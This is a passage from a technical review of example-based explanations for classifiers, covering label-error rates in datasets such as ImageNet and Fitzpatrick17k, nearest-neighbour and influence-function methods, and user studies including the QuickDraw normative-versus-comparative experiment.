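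### Measured error rates

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten well-known datasets. Their software flagged cases whose recorded label fitted badly with the probabilities from a model that had not trained on them. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged case, or a sample if there were too many, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong by this test. The estimated error rate is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged cases.

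Later work has checked whole datasets. Volkov's team re-annotated all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set from scratch. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgments on the skin disease dataset Fitzpatrick17k from 933 medical crowd workers. The workers looked for unsuitable images, near-duplicates and diagnoses that were "clearly wrong".

| Dataset | Contents | Labels judged wrong | Source |
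|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation set | photographs | 5.8% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation set | photographs | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
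| Fitzpatrick17k | skin photographs | 32% | Gröger and colleagues |

The estimate of label errors in ImageNet doubled once people looked at every image. It also depends on what counts as an error, because a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and a label can be correct for one object but does not cover the others.

The medical figure is much less certain. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* gives a mislabelling rate of only 3.4 per cent for the same collection. When three experienced dermatologists checked 400 of the crowd's judgments on labels, they agreed only moderately with each other, and their majority view matched the crowd's 67 per cent of the time. Some of the 32 per cent must therefore be disagreements between people who had only a photograph to judge from. Biopsy results could settle many of these disagreements,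 but the dataset doesn't include any.

### What label errors do to a display

If a share e of the labels in a pool are wrong, and the errors are independent of each other and of the selection, the chance that all k examples in a display have correct labels is:

P(all correct) = (1 − e)^k

If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, of five-example displays will have only correct labels, so nearly one display in four will contain at least one wrong label. At ImageNet's error rate of 12 per cent, 53 per cent of displays would be free of label errors, and at 32 per cent only 15 per cent would be. With a 5 per cent error rate, showing two examples instead of five raises the share of error-free displays to 90 per cent.

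A wrong label can make a prediction look less or more well supported than it is. In the invented example, the three nearest neighbours of (5, 5) have the true labels B, A and A. Mislabelling a1 as B would make two of the three appear to contradict the model, while mislabelling b1 as A would remove the only warning that the prediction might be wrong.

Errors in real pools tend to cluster. Gröger's team found that 21 per cent of Fitzpatrick17k consists of near-duplicates, such as a photograph and its thumbnail, or two views of the same patch of skin. A search for similar cases will often return such images together, and if they came from the same atlas entry, they probably have the same diagnosis, right or wrong. In the extreme case, all five examples in a display are copies of one image. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, 95 per cent of these displays are free of errors, compared with 77 per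 cent when errors are independent, but the other 5 per cent show the same wrong label five times.

The way a system selects examples can also make wrong labels more common among the examples it shows than in the pool as a whole. If every case in a region is really an A but 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, then every B label there is wrong. A system that looks for the nearest B in that region will always show a mislabelled case.

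### Class outliers

Selection by influence (the estimated effect of a training case on a prediction's loss) has a similar problem. Class outliers are cases that are mislabelled or don't clearly belong to any class. Nematov and colleagues explain in their paper on AIDE that these cases strongly affect where the model draws its boundary, so they tend to turn up as explanations for almost any prediction. A case that the model fits badly changes the parameters a lot during training, which affects the predictions for many other inputs.

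*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four methods for ranking training cases, using photographs of dogs and fish, and text messages labelled as spam or not. Influence functions estimate mathematically what removing a case would do. Datamodels trains many models on random subsets of the data to work out how much each case contributes. TraceIn adds up the effect of a case over training. RelatIF starts from influence functions but penalises cases with a large effect on the model overall.

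They judged the methods on three properties:

- Relevance is the average similarity between the query case and its examples, from 0 to 1.
- Distinguishability is how specific the examples are to the query case. One measure of it is overlap, the number of examples that two randomly chosen explanations share, divided by the number of different examples in the two together.
- Correctness uses a rule planted in the training labels, such as "all French messages are spam". Once the model has learned the rule, correctness is the share of examples for a French message that are also French, whether their labels follow the rule or break it.

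With five examples per explanation, the results were:

| Method | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

An overlap of 0.14 means that two unrelated photographs typically shared about one of their five examples. The examples that kept reappearing usually had high loss, and the most frequent were pictures that even people would find hard to classify. TraceIn also often repeated examples and mostly failed to find the planted rules.

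RelatIF avoided most of the repetition but did badly on correctness. The few messages that broke a planted rule had high loss because the model had learned the rule, but many messages that followed the rule also had high loss. RelatIF therefore excluded the messages that would have illustrated the rule. An outlier is noise for most query cases but may be the best available example for the few that resemble it. *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* (Nematov, 2024) therefore advises against removing outliers outright, and AIDE keeps those that are close to the query case.

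The experiment was small, with two datasets of two classes each. It measured loss rather than label errors, so it doesn't establish how many of the popular examples were mislabelled. The reported values for another measure, the active domain, don't fit its definition. It is defined as the share of the training set that ever appears in an explanation, which can't shrink when each explanation gets longer, yet the values fall as the number of examples per explanation rises from two to ten. The comparison between methods is probably still valid, since RelatIF used the widest range of examples at every length.

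### Training cases or held-out cases

The examples can come from the training set or from cases held out of training. Large models can often match every label in their training set. A display of training examples from such a model will never contain a visible mistake, however often the model fails on new inputs. If the model is right on 80 per cent of held-out cases, a display of five held-out examples will contain one misclassified case on average.

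A perfect fit also hides label errors, because the model has learned the wrong labels too, and its prediction for a mislabelled training example matches the label. In the experiment on incomes and biographies, training neighbours could serve as warnings because the random forests had misclassified some of their own training cases. A closer fit would have produced fewer warnings or none.

Held-out cases can reveal errors, but the model was not trained on them, so they can't explain where it learned a pattern and have no influence to measure. There are usually fewer held-out cases than training cases, so the nearest one tends to be further from the input being explained. A held-out case with a near-duplicate in the training set, such as a photograph whose thumbnail was included, has effectively been used for training.

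Cross-validation is a possible compromise. The developers split the data into parts, and for each part, they train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the cases in that part. Every case then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. But these models differ slightly from the one the user has to judge, so their mistakes are weaker evidence about it.

When a classifier appears to get a held-out case wrong, the label may be wrong instead. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the predictions of 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set with the new annotations. Judged by the original labels, one of the classifiers, a ResNet-50, misclassified about a quarter of the images, but 28 per cent of those images were mislabelled. Of the images that all 66 got wrong, 61 per cent were mislabelled. Across the whole pool, about 11 per cent of labels are wrong, so a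 misclassified neighbour's label is much less reliable than average.

About 5,500 of the 50,000 images had wrong labels, and the ResNet-50 seemed to misclassify roughly 3,500 of them. On the other 2,000 or so, the model predicted the same wrong class as the label, so a display would present its mistake as a correct prediction. This fits a finding by Northcutt's team that larger models, which can learn more detail, reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do.

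Held-out cases with well-checked labels are better for a user deciding whether to accept a prediction, while training cases are better for a developer who wants to know where a mistake came from. A system can show both if it marks each case as held-out or training.

### Checking the labels

Checking the labels starts with recording who or what produced each one, what evidence they had and whether they saw any model's predictions. Where software produced the labels, Rafferty and Rajan want the record to include its version, its rules and how it handled uncertain findings.

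The next step is to estimate the error rate of the pool's labels from a random sample. People should label the sample again without seeing the recorded labels or the predictions. If 10 of 200 sampled labels are wrong, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 per cent. A sample of suspicious cases can't replace the random one, because its error rate will be far higher than the pool's.

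Few teams can re-examine every example, so they should begin with the ones users will see most. To find these, a developer can run the selection method on a few thousand past query cases and count how often each example appears. With a method like influence functions, which often selects the same examples for different queries, checking a small number of the most frequent ones would cover a large share of what users see.

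Software that looks for label errors helps in some fields and hardly at all in others. When Gröger's team used several such programs to rank the skin images by how likely their labels were to be wrong, at most 35 of the top 100 had wrong labels. A random sample of 100 images would have contained about 32 wrong labels.

Rechecking only the labels that the model disagrees with misses wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. The corrections can only raise the model's agreement with the labels or leave it unchanged. For its report dataset, *CLEAR* (2025) used GPT-4o to find suspect labels, and a radiologist then re-annotated the selected reports from scratch. This kept GPT-4o's suggestions from influencing the new labels, but it did not correct wrong labels that GPT-4o agreed with. Rechecking a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements would show how common such errors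 are.

Some labels will remain in dispute, and the pool should record the disagreement. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a re-annotation that stores a probability for each class and derives a single label only when one class has a probability above one half. A display could describe the split in words, such as "three of five dermatologists chose malignant". Deleting disputed cases would remove the best comparisons for a query case that is itself ambiguous.

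One round of checking is unlikely to be enough. Volkov's team planned to settle its guidelines in advance but had to keep revising them as new kinds of cases turned up. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o's answers differed from those of the team's trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

### Gaps in the pool and privacy

Correct labels don't help if the pool has no cases like the one in question. Rafferty and Rajan point out that most public chest X-ray datasets come from a single hospital or health system, and that such datasets under-represent children, elderly people and minorities. If the pool has hardly any children, a search for cases similar to a child's will still return five neighbours, but most or all of them will be adults. Outcome labels also create gaps. A bank learns whether applicants repay only when it lends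 to them, so if the model made the lending decisions, the pool has no outcomes for applicants like those it turned down.

Showing real examples can also reveal private information about the people in them. In the report about pneumonia that the software misread, the dates are blank, but the text still mentions the patient's history of Hodgkin's lymphoma. A few such details may be enough for an acquaintance to recognise the patient. Showing a training case also reveals that the person's record was in the training set, which discloses their diagnosis if everyone in the set had the same disease. Developers can avoid much of this risk by showing examples only to staff who are already allowed to see the records. For other users, they can round ages or leave out rare details, although that makes it harder to judge how similar the case is.

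## Finding examples close to the case

Systems usually use a nearest-neighbour search to find the few cases in the pool that resemble the query case. The developer decides how to represent each case, how to measure the distance between two representations and how many cases to return. The program then computes the distance from the query case to every case in the pool and returns the closest ones. Each of the developer's decisions can change which examples the user sees, and sometimes which class they seem to support.

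### Representation, distance and number

The simplest representation is the list of raw features, but then the choice of units affects which examples are nearest. In the invented example, recording x1 in units a tenth of the size would make every difference in x1 ten times larger, and a1 would replace b1 as the nearest neighbour of (5, 5). Developers usually prevent this by dividing each feature by its spread in the data.

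The measure of distance matters just as much. Cosine distance, a popular alternative to straight-line distance, treats each list of numbers as an arrow from the origin and compares only the arrows' directions. The arrow for case b3, at (8, 9), points in almost the same direction as the query case's arrow, so switching to cosine distance moves b3 from joint last place to second.

| Search on the invented data | Three nearest | True labels |
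|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | b1, a1, a2 | B, A, A |
| Straight-line distance, x1 in smaller units | a1, b1, a2 | A, B, A |
| Cosine distance | b1, b3, a1 | B, B, A |

Cosine distance is a poor choice here because it ignores the size of the numbers, and the model's prediction depends on their sum. It makes more sense for embeddings, where the overall size of the numbers often means little.

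Raw features work badly for images, since moving a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every feature. Most systems therefore search on embeddings taken from the model, which reflect what the model has learned to distinguish. However, two cases with similar embeddings can look quite different to a person. For example, the invented model computes only the sum internally, so that sum is its embedding. A case at (0, 10) has the same sum as the query case, so the distance between their embeddings is zero, although the two cases are 7 units apart on the features.

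The number of neighbours can also change the result. With straight-line distance, the nearest neighbour of (5, 5) is a B, the nearest three are two As and a B, and the nearest four are split evenly. With five, the majority depends on whether the program picks a3 or b3, which are equally far away. A system can instead return every case within a fixed radius. The number of cases returned shows how crowded the area is, but sometimes there are none.

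### Weights that add up to the prediction

When neighbours vote on the class, the examples account for the whole prediction. An explanation of this kind is an example attribution. It gives each training case a weight, and the weights multiplied by the labels add up to the prediction:

prediction = w1 × y1 + w2 × y2 + … + wn × yn

Here y is a case's label as a number (1 for B and 0 for A) and w is its weight. The earlier plain count and similarity-weighted average for the three nearest neighbours of (5, 5) are both example attributions, with these weights:

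| Case | Label | Equal weights | Weights from 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| a1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| a2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| Vote for B | | 33% | 57% |

Class A wins if the three cases have equal votes, but class B wins if the votes are weighted, so a user who sees the cases without their weights can't tell which class won.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) apply example attribution to image classifiers. Their method, EBE-DNN, passes every training image and the query image through a trained neural network up to a chosen layer, and uses that layer's output as the embedding. It then finds the k training images whose embeddings have the smallest cosine distance to the query image's embedding. The most common label among them becomes the prediction, and the k images with their labels are the explanation.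 Each image has a weight of 1/k, and the researchers leave weighting by distance to future work.

They tested the method with every layer of ResNet18, a network with 20 convolutional layers, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first layers returned images with similar colours. The middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The last layers returned vehicles in general, some of which didn't look much like the query image.

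The choice of layer had a large effect on accuracy. On the digits and clothes, the neighbours' vote was often more accurate than the network, and middle layers gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, the vote matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but was much less accurate at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The number of neighbours mattered far less, and Dong and colleagues suggest ten for CIFAR-10. A developer could not have predicted the drop at layer 15 from the layer's position, and so has to test the layers, preferably on images other than those used to report the final accuracy.

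The vote and the network can be similarly accurate and still make different predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 20 per cent of cases. When they disagree, the neighbours explain a prediction that the network did not make.

### Neighbours that did not produce the prediction

A neural network doesn't look up past cases when it classifies a new one. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, therefore argues that explaining a prediction with similar cases is a bad idea unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or a similar model. The argument relies on soundness, which requires an explanation to contain nothing but the truth. An explanation that presents neighbours as the basis of a prediction is unsound if the model never used them, and Dodge said in a talk that designers who give such explanations are "lying to people". The argument would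 also rule out most uses of examples. Dodge infers from a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, that at most 3.3 per cent of submissions used nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Unsound explanations can contradict the predictions they are supposed to explain. Dodge and other researchers had earlier studied explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. Each explanation gave the reoffending rate among people whose recorded features were identical to those of the person in the case. In 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of these people had the outcome the model predicted.

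Dodge also doubts that distance means much. A small step can change the prediction near the model's boundary but not far from it. Missing features make distance even less meaningful. Without x2 in the invented data, a1 would be identical to the query case and b1 would be only the second nearest. An insurer's records might include mileage and night driving but leave out alcohol consumption, so two drivers who look alike in the records could carry very different risks.

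The objection is sound when a system presents neighbours as the reason for a network's prediction. It is much weaker when the display is titled "similar past cases and their outcomes", a title that doesn't imply anything about how the network works. The 16 per cent of cases in which the outcomes of similar people contradict the prediction are a defect in an explanation of the model, but they may be a useful warning to someone deciding whether to accept the prediction. Missing features are a problem for both kinds of display.

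### Letting the neighbours decide

Developers can also avoid the objection by having the neighbours make the prediction, as in EBE-DNN. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, develop this idea for text under the name "wrapper boxes". They train a language model on the task as usual, then pass the embedding from just before its final classification step to a simple classifier. The classifier can be a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree in which the training cases that reach the same end point vote, or a set of clusters that each have one label.

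They tried three language models on two tasks: recognising toxic statements, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nearest-neighbour vote was about as accurate as the original network:

| Accuracy | BART-large | DeBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements, network | 80.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Toxic statements, neighbours' vote | 81.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
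| Sentence pairs, network | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| Sentence pairs, neighbours' vote | 90.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% |

Replacing the final step of a model can change which errors it makes, even when its accuracy barely changes. With BART-large, the decision tree was slightly more accurate overall than the network at detecting toxic statements, but it caught 60 per cent of them, compared with the network's 70 per cent. A team that replaces the final step of a tested model therefore has to test it again. The team also has to store the training cases for as long as the system is in use, and searching them may slow predictions.

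Su and colleagues say that the examples are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network, and that the explanation is complete only if the user sees every case that voted. Letting fewer cases vote makes the display simpler but may reduce accuracy. If the display shows only some of the voters and most of the nearest ones disagree with the prediction, the researchers suggest showing the nearest set whose majority agrees with it. On the invented data, a display with room for one of the three voters would then show a1 instead of b1. The example would match the prediction, but the user would not see b1, the only sign that the prediction might be wrong.

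With a wrapper, someone can contest a decision by identifying the training cases behind it. The researchers looked for sets of training cases whose removal would change a given prediction. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper, they found such a set for every test input, with a median size of 211 cases for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. In the invented example, removing a1 is enough, because b2 replaces it among the three nearest neighbours and B then wins the equal vote by two to one.

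In these tests, however, the embedding stayed fixed. The network had learned it from all the training cases, including those the researchers later removed from the vote. The tests therefore measure how the vote depends on the removed cases, but not how those cases affected the embedding.

The main thing a faithful vote leaves unexplained is why the network places these cases close together. Nematov and colleagues cite a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. If such a network supplied the embedding, the nearest neighbours of a husky in snow might all be wolves in snow. The display would show exactly which cases produced the prediction, but the user would still have to notice that the images share a snowy background.

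### Influence as a product of three terms

Measuring the influence of each training case is another way to link a prediction to the training data. The standard method, influence functions, estimates how the model's parameters would change if a case counted slightly less, which avoids refitting the model without each case in turn. Nematov et al. and *Concept Influence* (2026) give much the same derivation.

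Let θ be the model's parameters after training, z the training case and q the query case. Suppose that z counts a little more, by an amount ε, so that training minimises the total loss plus ε times the loss on z. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every value of ε:

(gradient of the total loss) + ε × g(z) = 0

The gradient g(z) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that shows how fast the loss on z would rise as that parameter rises. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the parameters respond:

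H × (dθ/dε) + g(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction around the minimum. By the chain rule, the loss on the query case changes at the rate g(q) × dθ/dε. Setting ε to −1 removes the minus sign and leaves:

influence of z on q ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The last term, g(z), is the training case's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large where the total loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The first term, g(q), gives the resulting change in the loss on the query case. As with exact influence, a positive result means the training case helps. Some papers use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of giving a case more weight.

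A model with one parameter illustrates the calculation. It predicts a value by multiplying x by θ, and its loss is half the squared error. Suppose training gives θ = 2 and the squares of the training x values add up to 100, which is the Hessian for this model. One training case has x = 1 and a recorded value of 1. The model predicts 2, so the error is 1, and the gradient, which is the error times x, is also 1. The query case has x = 3 and a value of 5. The model predicts 6, so the error is again 1 and the gradient is 3. The estimated influence is 3 × 1/100 × 1 = 0.03. Removing the training case and refitting changes θ to 199/99, or about 2.01, and raises the query case's loss from 0.5 to about 0.531, so the estimate is close to the true change of 0.031.

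A query case without a true label has no loss, but a system can compute one by assuming the predicted class is right. Nematov and colleagues prove that, with two classes and the usual logistic loss, assuming the other label reverses the sign of every influence score and multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The most influential training cases stay the same, but the helpful ones become harmful and vice versa.

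Ranking training cases by influence often gives different examples from ranking them by similarity. An exact copy of the query case has almost no influence if the model already fits it nearly perfectly, because its gradient is close to zero. Class outliers have large gradients, so they can have a large influence on query cases they don't resemble. To keep the examples relevant, AIDE adds embedding similarity to the size of the influence, and in its experiments similarity had four times the weight of influence.

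Influence can also reveal connections between cases that aren't apparent from the cases themselves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites work on a network trained on two arithmetic tasks, where influence reflected whether two cases relied on the same circuit in the network.

### Whether the estimates are reliable in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters and that the Hessian has an inverse. Both assumptions usually fail for deep networks. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss is often flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. For large models, the Hessian is also too big to compute, so programs approximate it.

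*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined those experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). According to Nematov and colleagues, the 2023 paper found influence functions less fragile than they had seemed and objected to judging them by refitting, because refitting a network involves chance.

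Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe the removal test as "not broken, just noisy". Training the same network twice on the same data generally gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Removing one case from a large dataset has a tiny effect by comparison, so a single refit is a poor measure of it. They also prove that, after long enough training and under several technical conditions, influence functions approximate the effect of giving a case less weight throughout training, even if the loss has many minima. In a small experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90 per cent late in training.

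This is a good defence of the formula as a description of what happens on average over many training runs. It is less helpful for explaining a single prediction by one model, especially one whose training stopped early.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test in *Under the Influence*. They chose properties that a language model could learn, such as a point of grammar or a fact. For each one, they divided the training text into sentences with the property and sentences without it. They trained one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first model had presumably learned the answers from the sentences with the property. Then they ranked about five million training sentences by influence on each answer and counted how many of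 the top ten had the property.

With the grammar model trained on the most text, up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences had the right construction for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, although the figure was considerably higher for models trained on less text. For facts, the best figures were 35 per cent with one collection of training text and 26 per cent with another. These figures are far above chance, and many of the other sentences were related, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". But for facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia-trained model contained only one of the two names, and 19 per cent contained both. For reflexives, BM25, an old method that ranks text by matching words, found the right construction every time.

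To isolate the grammatical property, Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one. This required knowing which answer was correct, which helped influence functions in a way that would not be possible in practice. For some of the properties, influence on the correct answer alone was not enough. But their models were small, and they trained each on a single random seed, so larger models may behave differently.

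Influence estimates are improving. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, replaces the inverse Hessian with repeated sampling of nearby parameters and matches the best classical methods. For now, influence is a reasonable tool for a developer who can read dozens of training cases to find a problem, but the evidence doesn't justify telling a user that one training case is responsible for a prediction.

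### Similar to the model or similar to people

Users can only learn from a neighbour if they can see how it resembles the query case. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Liu, Tian and colleagues show how badly a good classifier can do at finding such neighbours. (This is a different Liu from the first author of *OLMoTrace*.) They trained a classifier on a mixture of class labels and people's judgments of similarity. Crowd workers saw a reference image and two others, and chose which of the two looked more like the reference. Each answer forms a triplet, and its loss is:

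max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

Here d is the distance in the embedding. The loss is zero when the chosen image is closer to the reference than the rejected one by at least 1. If the distances are 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the images until the gap reaches 1. The researchers weighted this loss and the ordinary classification loss equally.

The two tasks were telling butterflies from moths (200 images and 4,000 triplets) and recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays (3,166 images and 2,000 triplets). Ordinary classifiers were over 97 per cent accurate on both. The participants, who had no medical training, saw the query image and the nearest training image from each class, but not the model's prediction. Another group saw a random image from each class instead of the nearest.

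| Participants' accuracy | Butterflies and moths | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours from the ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random examples | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neighbours from the embedding trained with triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary embedding came from a classifier that was almost always right, yet its neighbours were less useful than random images for insects and no more useful for X-rays. The abstract reports improvements over random examples of 17.8 points for insects and 13.2 points for X-rays. The improvements over the ordinary embedding are 34.8 and 15.3 points, respectively.

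When people compared the two embeddings' nearest images from the predicted class, they barely had a preference. They chose the triplet-trained embedding's image as more similar 53 per cent of the time for insects and 52 per cent for X-rays, and the X-ray result was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the image of the other class, which that comparison left out. A simulation with invented insects supports this. A program standing in for a person preferred the triplet-trained embedding's examples from the other class at least as often as those from the predicted class, and usually more often.

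The simulation also tested whether the triplets were just a second way of supplying class labels. When the researchers generated triplets from the labels alone, the resulting examples were less useful than those from the ordinary embedding, so the benefit seems to come from the information about perception.

An easier option would be to leave the classifier alone and search for examples with a separate model trained only on human judgments of similarity. Liu and colleagues advise against using such examples to justify a prediction, because the similarity would have nothing to do with the model that made it. They call this persuasion rather than justification. Their method uses a single embedding for both classification and search, but the developer has to collect the judgments and retrain the classifier. The judgments should also come from people like the eventual users, since a radiologist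 and a layperson may see different resemblances between two X-rays.

### When no example is close

Even the nearest case in the pool can be very different from the query case. *Comparables XAI* adapts a technique used by estate agents, who start from the known price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. The method moves from the example to the query case in small steps, usually changing one feature at a time, and uses the model to estimate how much each step changes the value. Training the path means balancing how closely it follows the model against keeping the steps few, even and easy to read.

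In one of the paper's illustrations, the first example is a house with a known price of 600,000 dollars. The house being valued is smaller, which takes off 76,800 dollars. It is in better condition, which adds 2,800, and slightly closer to the city centre, which adds 44,800. The adjusted price is about 571,000 dollars. A second house, adjusted from 710,000 to about 662,000, is slightly more similar and gets a little more weight. The weighted average is about 620,000 dollars.

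The model's own prediction for the house is only 505,000 dollars. Part of the difference arises because the model underestimated the known prices of both examples, by about 46,000 and 80,000 dollars. If the steps followed the model exactly, each adjusted price would be the model's prediction corrected by its error on that example, or about 550,000 and 585,000 dollars. The figures in the illustration are higher, so its steps follow the model only roughly.

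In the main user study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries from examples with known values. One group saw only the examples. Each of the other three groups also saw either a linear regression through the examples, straight-line adjustments or the step-by-step adjustments. Each person gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. The group with step-by-step adjustments had the smallest errors and the narrowest ranges, and the other three groups did not differ reliably. Errors fell when people had two examples instead of one, and rose again between three and four. Because every group saw examples, the study can't show how much the adjusted examples help compared with a prediction alone.

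The extra detail has drawbacks. In an earlier study with 25 students, some found the full table of steps overwhelming and usually kept it closed. One of five property professionals interviewed warned that the houses between the example and the query case are hypothetical and "lack real market prices". Only the starting value is recorded, and the model estimates every adjustment. The method could extend to classification by adjusting the probability of a class, but the studies covered only numerical predictions.

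Adjustments are also least trustworthy when the pool has few similar cases, which is when users need them most. If a pool of X-rays includes hardly any children because the training data had hardly any, the model has had little chance to learn what a difference in age means, and an adjustment from an adult to a child would be a guess. It is then better to show how far away the nearest case is, or to tell the user that the pool has no comparable case.

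## Showing examples from the predicted class

A search for similar cases can cover the whole pool or only one class. Many displays contain only normative examples, which come from the class the model predicted. In the experiment that introduced the term, it seems to have referred to a slightly different display.

### The QuickDraw experiment

The QuickDraw sketches come from an online game by Google, in which players have 20 seconds to draw a given word while a neural network guesses the word. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook added explanations to the game in the form of drawings from the network's training set, and tested them on 1,150 users.

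Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) describe the two kinds of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. A normative explanation showed similar drawings from the same class, such as other people's drawings of avocados. A comparative explanation showed similar drawings from up to three other classes, such as pears or potatoes. Users then rated how well they understood the system and how capable they thought it was.

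The explanations did not affect users' ratings when the network had recognised the drawing. When it had not, users who saw normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations did not reliably improve either rating. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that they sometimes exposed the algorithm's limitations and may have surprised people. For example, someone who had drawn a recognisable avocado might think less of a network that classed it as closer to a potato. Another possible reason, according to Delaney and colleagues, is that users had to take in several other classes at once. In that case the result may be due more to the layout than to comparison itself.

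"The same class" is ambiguous when the network guesses wrong. If a player draws an avocado and the network guesses "potato", the normative drawings could be avocados or potatoes, but they were almost certainly avocados. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, which uses the study to illustrate a design guideline, describes the display as drawings that "taught the system what an avocado looks like". Delaney and colleagues' account mentions pears and potatoes, which also make sense as alternatives if the player meant to draw an avocado. In the current version of the game, Google labels the class the player was asked for as the "correct match" and separately lists the sketches that the network found more similar.

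The two readings give opposite names to the same drawings whenever the network is wrong:

| Drawings shown when the network takes an avocado for a potato | Named by the word the player was given | Named by the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Avocados | Normative | Comparative |
| Potatoes | Comparative | Normative |

Most later work and most software can only use the right-hand column, because nobody knows the true label of a new case. The difference between the columns matters here because they agree for recognised drawings, and the study found its effects only on unrecognised ones. Its favourable result for normative examples therefore concerns people who already knew the right answer and saw correct examples of it. The result is not evidence that examples from a wrongly predicted class help anyone, and the study probably counted such examples as comparative.

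The result is also limited because users reported how well they felt they understood the system, which doesn't show whether they did. Their opinion of its ability rose just after it had failed. A game's owner may welcome that, but it would be worrying in a system that reads X-rays.

### How later writers use the terms

Prajescu and Confalonieri define normative explanations as examples from the same category as the given case. In their legal setting, a new case has no outcome yet, so its category can only be the predicted outcome, while a precedent's category is the outcome a court decided. A program using this definition would search for precedents whose recorded outcome matches the prediction.

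Prajescu and Confalonieri also note that lawyers in common-law systems cite both precedents with the same outcome and similar cases that ended differently. In court, a lawyer can leave out an unfavorable precedent because the opposing lawyer is there to find it. When a judge sees only normative examples, nobody is there to find the similar cases that ended differently.

Later summaries of the research also differ from the original findings. *Comparables XAI* cites the QuickDraw study for the claim that comparative examples reveal an AI system's limitations more effectively than normative ones. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook offered this only as a possible reason why comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), lists both normative and comparative examples as improving people's subjective understanding.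 In the QuickDraw study, only normative examples did so reliably, and only after a failure.

The term "normative" isn't used only for examples. Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023), in *Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations*, report an experiment on machine learning for reliability maintenance. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred instead of another, and it can be a rule or a sentence as well as a past case. The paper's use of a similar pair of terms is therefore no reason to count the experiment as evidence about examples from the predicted class.

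### Nearest or typical members, and how many

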